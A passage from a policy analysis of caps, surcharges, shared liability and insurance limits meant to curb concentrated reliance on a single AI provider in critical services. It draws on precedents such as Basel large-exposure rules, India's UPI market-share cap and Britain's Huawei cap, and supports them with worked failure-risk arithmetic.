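A tool that makes switching easier can become a shared point of failure. Some companies sell gateways, which send each request to whichever model is available or cheapest. A bank with three models behind one gateway loses access to all three if the gateway fails, unless it kept a direct connection to at least one. A security flaw in widely used protocol software could affect agents from every provider.

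Regulators could therefore require standard formats that let users leave a provider, while limiting live connections. In the ambulance example, the service could cap automatic reservations at twice the usual hourly number and send any further requests to a person. The faulty triage agent could then reserve only some of the vehicles, and someone would notice the fault within the hour.

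## Caps, surcharges and other limits on total reliance

Fallbacks, oversight and switching rights make heavy reliance on AI safer, but they leave every organisation free to choose the same provider. A government could also limit reliance directly, by capping one model's share of a task such as emergency triage or by making each new user of a dominant model pay a surcharge. Either policy makes sense only if dividing the work among several providers does enough good.

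### One provider or four

Suppose one provider runs AI triage for every hospital in a country and has a 1 per cent chance each year of a long failure. The government then divides the hospitals equally among four providers, each with the same 1 per cent chance, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9 per cent.

Failures become almost four times as common, but nearly all of them stop triage at only a quarter of the hospitals. The average loss of service doesn't change. The country gains only if losing all triage at once does more than four times the harm of losing a quarter of it, which seems likely where hospitals rely on their neighbours.

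The gain is smaller if all four providers share a component, as the variance result for correlated firms implies. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the share of hospitals affected.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of any failure | Yearly chance that everything stops | Average service lost | Average harm (one provider = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
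| One provider | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| Four independent providers | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 26 |
| Four providers, shared cloud causes half of each one's failures | 2.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 63 |
| Four providers, shared cloud causes all failures | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100 |

Independent providers cut the harm by about three-quarters, but that benefit is halved if a cloud they share causes half the failures. In the last row, each of the four providers has 25 per cent of the market, which would satisfy a 30 per cent cap, yet the hospitals are no safer than with a single provider.

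Smaller providers may also be less reliable. In this example, four independent providers would still do less harm than one if each had less than a 3.6 per cent chance of failing. With a cloud that fails one year in 200, that threshold drops to about 2.4 per cent.

### Limits on a bank's large exposures

Banking has long limited dependence on any single counterparty, such as a borrower or trading partner. The Basel Committee's international standard *Large exposures* limits a bank's exposure to one counterparty, meaning the amount it has at stake, to 25 per cent of its Tier 1 capital, the core funds that absorb its losses. The limit is 15 per cent for exposures between the world's most systemically important banks.

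The bank bears the cost of the limit, because it has to turn down business or find other borrowers. Ordinary capital rules assume that a bank spreads its lending across an unlimited number of small loans, and the limit protects the bank when that assumption is badly wrong. The limit can also reduce contagion when the counterparty is another bank, according to the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures*.

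However, the limit applies to each bank separately and does not cap the total that all banks lend to one company. A hundred banks could each lend 20 per cent of their capital to the same company and all comply, but if the company collapsed and repaid nothing, together they would lose a fifth of their capital. A similar rule for AI could stop each hospital from giving too much of its work to one provider and still let that provider become essential to the whole country.

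Cecchetti and colleagues think large-exposure rules may need adjusting because AI could concentrate banks' exposures while also improving their risk management. They don't propose a new numerical limit, and they seem to mean financial exposures, not dependence on an AI supplier.

### India's cap on payment apps

India has a cap on a provider's share of a whole payment system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people pay from their bank accounts through apps such as PhonePe and Google Pay. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, decided in November 2020 that no outside app should handle more than 30 per cent of payments, measured over three months. NPCI's *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2020) said the cap was meant to address risks to the system.

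The cap works by limiting new sign-ups. Under NPCI's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021), an app gets a first warning when its share reaches 25 per cent and a second above 27 per cent. Above 30 per cent it must stop signing up new customers, though existing customers can keep using it to pay. NPCI can grant an exemption of up to six months, during which the app may accept no more than half of the people who apply.

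NPCI has never made the largest apps comply with the cap. The original deadline was the end of 2022. NPCI extended it to the end of 2024 in its *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2022), citing the "significant potential of digital payments". It then extended the deadline to 31 December 2026, according to Inc42's *NPCI Extends Deadline For 30% Market Cap On UPI Apps Till 2026*. A third extension is likely, though NPCI had not decided by 30 November, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share cap* (2026).

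In October 2026, PhonePe handled 45.1 per cent of payments and Google Pay 31.9 per cent. Their combined share had fallen from 85.1 to 77 per cent in two years. At their recent rates of decline, Google Pay could fall below 30 per cent within a year, but PhonePe would take nearly 12 years.

Stopping PhonePe from signing up new users would make its share fall faster, but not by much at first. If its volume stayed constant, total UPI payments would have to grow by half before its share fell to 30 per cent. That growth would come from people joining other apps, which need money to attract them. Bringing back a fee on merchants could provide that money, according to Business Standard, but this had not happened by the end of November. One source suggested that PhonePe would not welcome even a 40 per cent limit.

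PhonePe's executives dispute the need for a cap. Rahul Chari, the company's technology chief, called systemic risk "a solved engineering problem" and said that customers could replace one app with another. That is reasonable if the app fails for one customer. But if PhonePe failed for everyone, the remaining apps would need to handle 82 per cent more payments than usual, so the argument depends on their spare capacity. The cap doesn't protect against a failure of UPI's central system, which all the apps depend on.

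### Britain's cap on Huawei

Britain's cap on Huawei began as advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In January 2020, NCSC (2020) advised telecoms operators to keep "high risk vendors" out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and to limit them to 35 per cent in other parts of their 5G and full-fibre networks. It chose the figure to balance the danger from such vendors against the danger of having too few suppliers. American sanctions then cut Huawei off from chip technology, and in July the centre advised operators not to buy 5G equipment affected by the sanctions.

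The UK government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027, and in October 2022 it sent legal orders to 35 operators, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). It kept the cap, which became binding after 31 July 2023 for 5G and after 31 October 2023 for full fibre under the *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*. The 5G cap lasts until the ban at the end of 2027, but the direction gives no end date for the fibre cap.

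One of the UK government's reasons for capping Huawei's share of networks at 35 per cent was the risk of "national dependency". In July 2019, Huawei had an estimated 44 per cent of the full-fibre network and 35 per cent of the mobile access network. The government didn't set a lower cap or an earlier deadline because operators had too few other suppliers and the pandemic had slowed the removal of equipment. A faster change could have made the networks less reliable.

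Operators have to meet the 5G cap separately for each kind of site. In the order's example, an operator with 6,000 large 5G masts and 1,000 small ones may use Huawei equipment at no more than 2,100 of the large masts and 350 of the small ones. Further limits cover other types of hardware and the traffic that passes through Huawei equipment. A cap on AI would need similar detail, because otherwise a hospital could comply by using a dominant model for all its triage and other models for its letters.

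The Huawei cap is a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears. The government imposed it on a company it distrusted, which is very different from limiting a safe model that has become popular. The cap also let a single rival supply the remaining 65 per cent of a network, so it could reduce dependence on Huawei while increasing dependence on that rival.

### Pressure on clearing houses

Supervisors can also press firms to diversify without publishing a maximum level of reliance. Clearing houses stand between the buyers and sellers of financial contracts and pay one side if the other defaults, so a long interruption at one could disrupt a whole market. Alexander (2026) reports in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* that regulators and clearing houses' own risk officers see dependence on a few technology suppliers as a barrier to resilience.

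The clearing house would pay for the second supplier, but would be safer only if it could run its whole service on either cloud, which costs more than splitting the work between the two.

### Capital add-ons and surcharges

A cap forbids reliance beyond some point, while a surcharge lets users continue if the benefit to them is worth the price. The nearest idea in finance is the Pillar 2 add-on, extra capital that a supervisor can require a particular bank to hold. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that supervisors could require it when they consider a bank's use or oversight of AI imprudent.

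The bank, not the AI provider, would bear this cost. The add-on also depends on how well the bank manages AI, so a careful bank would pay nothing extra even if every other bank used the same model. To limit total reliance, a surcharge would have to rise with the number of banks that already rely on the provider.

Suppose each AI provider has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, and a failure costs the public €10,000 times the square of the number of banks affected. If one more bank joins a provider with 60 customers, the expected harm rises by €12,100 a year. If it joins a provider with 20, the expected harm rises by €4,100. Surcharges equal to these amounts would make the larger provider €8,000 a year more expensive. A bank could still choose the larger provider if its better model were worth more than that extra €8,000 to the bank, whereas a strict cap would prevent it from doing so.

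To set a surcharge, the regulator needs a figure for the harm, and nobody has a reliable one. A surcharge ten times too small would change hardly anyone's choice. Outside finance, the surcharge would also have to be a levy, because hospitals, for example, have no capital requirement to raise. A levy takes money from the same budget that pays for fallback staff.

### Making AI providers share the loss

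"Skin in the game" requirements would apply to AI providers. Cecchetti and colleagues compare them to the collateral that mortgage borrowers must put up and to the money that hedge fund managers invest in their own funds. They think such requirements could reduce some systemic risks without burdening society unnecessarily, but only if the law first makes clear who is responsible when an AI system does harm.

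The triage example shows why an ordinary refund isn't enough. If 100 hospitals each pay a provider €200,000 a year, refunding them all for one lost day costs the provider about €55,000. Using the earlier invented figures, a day without triage at all 100 hospitals costs them and their patients €50 million. If the provider had to pay a tenth of that, it would owe €5 million, or €50,000 per hospital. Under the same rule, a provider serving only ten hospitals, whose patients could go to neighbouring hospitals, would owe €12,000 per hospital.

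The provider's expected cost per customer would therefore rise as it came to dominate the market, even if no regulator capped its market share. The provider could respond by charging more, separating its systems so that an outage affected fewer hospitals at once, or paying hospitals to keep a fallback. It might also stop selling to hospitals, especially if courts found it hard to decide how much harm an outage had caused.

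Some catastrophes would cost more than any developer could pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that the other leading developers cover what the responsible developer cannot. Each company's share would depend on its risk, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. American insurers already support funds that pay the customers of an insolvent insurer, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges banks according to their risk.

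Friedman argues that developers would then watch one another's safety and share tools for controlling AI. A developer that expected its rivals to pay might become careless, so in the simplest version they pay only after it has run out of money. Friedman accepts that governments might want exceptions for a company whose collapse would do further harm. A developer that many hospitals depended on would have a good case for one, so this exception could reward the dependence that a limit on reliance tries to reduce.

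The proposal addresses catastrophic harm and would need changes to discourage dependence. For example, revenue is a poor guide to how many critical functions a developer supports, so the formula would have to count those functions directly.

Shared liability could also cause several developers to fail at once. Suppose a catastrophe costs $100 billion, the developer responsible can pay $20 billion, and three rivals owe the other $80 billion. If the bill bankrupted the rivals too, hospitals that had chosen one of them for safety could lose their service. Collecting contributions in advance, or spreading payments over many years, would make this less likely. The shared safety tools have a similar drawback, since a flaw in one could affect every developer's models.

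### Insurers' limits on accumulated losses

Insurers already have a commercial reason to avoid too much dependence on one thing. A company that covers homes against hurricanes limits how many it insures on one stretch of coast, because a single storm could damage them all. Insurers call the amount they could lose in one event their accumulation.

The same practice could apply to AI. Suppose an insurer promises each hospital €500,000 if its triage fails and will risk losing up to €25 million in one event. It can cover 50 hospitals that use the same model. The next hospital would have to choose a different model or pay more so that the insurer could pass on some of the risk. The insurer would also have a reason to find out which model each triage product uses, and it could refuse cover to a software company that wouldn't say.

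This limits each insurer's losses but not the country's reliance, and even prompt payouts wouldn't treat patients affected by a failure. Ten insurers could each cover 50 hospitals that use the same model, and hospitals that couldn't get insurance might use the model uninsured. Insurers could also exclude AI failures from their policies, which would remove the incentive to diversify. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that if insurers sell a lot of this cover, the risk could become concentrated among them.

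### Choosing a threshold

The limits of 25, 30 and 35 per cent are somewhat arbitrary. But the Basel limit is better founded than a cap on market share because it depends on how much loss the bank's capital can absorb. For critical services, the equivalent of capital is the ability to do the work when a provider fails.

Suppose the failed provider has a share *s* of the work, its rivals can increase their output by a fraction *g*, and staff can do a fraction *h* of the interrupted work by hand. The country can cope if

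*s* ≤ *g*(1 − *s*) + *hs*, which means *s* ≤ *g* / (1 + *g* − *h*).

| Interrupted work that staff can do by hand | Largest safe share if rivals can do 20% more |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 70% | 40% |
| All of it | 100% |

A limit set in this way would rise as fallbacks improved, so hospitals could rely more heavily on a good model if they proved in drills that they could manage without it. If staff could do everything by hand, there would be no need for a cap. The formula covers only outages, and a regulator would still have to decide how much of the work was essential. But it gives the regulator something to measure when deciding whether to set the cap at, say, 30 or 40 per cent.

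### When the alternatives are worse

The strongest argument against a cap is that it may give users a worse model every day to avoid a rare failure. Suppose a country has a million urgent patients a year, and all its hospitals use a model that misses 2 in 100 of them. Capping that model at 30 per cent of patients moves the other 700,000 to models that miss 3 in 100, so the hospitals miss 7,000 more urgent patients every year.

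If the cap completely prevented a failure with a 1 per cent yearly chance, that failure would have to cause 700,000 missed cases to justify the cap. That is more than eight months of the country's urgent patients. If the other models missed only one more patient in 10,000, the cap would cause 70 more missed cases a year, and preventing a failure that caused 7,000 would be enough to justify it. That is between two and three days of urgent patients, so the cap could be worthwhile.

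A cap is therefore reasonable only where several models are about equally good and about equally secure. Moving hospitals from a well-protected model to one that criminals can easily manipulate would reduce reliance but raise model risk. An Indian-style rule that stops new customers from joining does less damage than one that makes existing customers leave, but it is hardest on late adopters. For example, a small rural hospital might be refused the best model because big city hospitals had already bought it.

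### Evasion through intermediaries

A developer that reached its limit could evade it by selling the same model through three software companies under different names. The Basel Committee addresses a similar problem by treating "connected counterparties" as one. Two companies are connected if one controls the other or if financial trouble at one would probably spread to the other. They can also be connected because both get most of their funding from the same source and couldn't replace it.

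This test would suit AI well if "model" or "cloud" replaced "funding". Two triage products would count as one if both needed the same model and couldn't switch in time. Under the Basel Committee's rule, a bank can count two companies separately by showing its supervisor that one could find other partners soon enough if the other failed. A software company could similarly show that it had tested a second model. Banks have to look for economic links only when an exposure exceeds 5 per cent of their Tier 1 capital, which keeps the work manageable.

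The Huawei order is stricter, covering equipment sold under any brand if it contains hardware, software or firmware that Huawei made or designed, with some exceptions such as parts that don't process data. Operators calculate their own percentages, and the UK government's *Monitoring direction under s105Z12* has the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, collect them for five classes of mast. Masts stay in place, but software can send each request to a different model, so an AI regulator would probably need usage records from both developers and software companies, and would have to check that they matched.

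### Who could impose a limit

NPCI can cap an app's share because every app has to connect to a system it runs. If an app doesn't comply, NPCI can block new customers centrally. No organisation has that control in AI, where users can buy models directly, through clouds or inside other products.

A government would therefore probably need a new law. The British government had managed risky telecoms suppliers partly through advice and agreements, and it sought powers to impose limits through *The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020*. A 35 per cent cap became binding for 5G three and a half years after the first advice on it. The government also had to judge each order proportionate and necessary for national security. It could hardly make that judgement about an AI developer merely because the developer had too many customers, so a general cap would need a different legal basis, such as the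 continuity of essential services.

Limits also conflict with policies that encourage people to adopt AI. In its first extension, NPCI delayed a rule meant to reduce risk, partly because it wanted more people to make digital payments. The conflict need not be severe, because a cap on one provider's share lets total use keep growing. NPCI expected UPI to gain so many new users that smaller apps could grow without taking customers from the largest ones.

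For the same reason, a share cap doesn't limit a country's total reliance on AI. If four unrelated developers each ran a quarter of hospital triage, every hospital would still depend on AI. To limit total reliance, a regulator could require staff to handle one case in ten without AI, or ban AI from some tasks. Cecchetti and colleagues note that limits on particular uses, which legislators write mainly to protect individuals, can also reduce common exposures and excessive trust.

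DORA, the AI Act and the British regime for critical third parties do not set a maximum share for an AI provider, and DORA's preamble rejects rigid caps for now. British MPs debated but did not adopt a limit on managed service providers' customers. That limit could have affected companies that run AI for hospitals, but not a developer that only sold access to its model.
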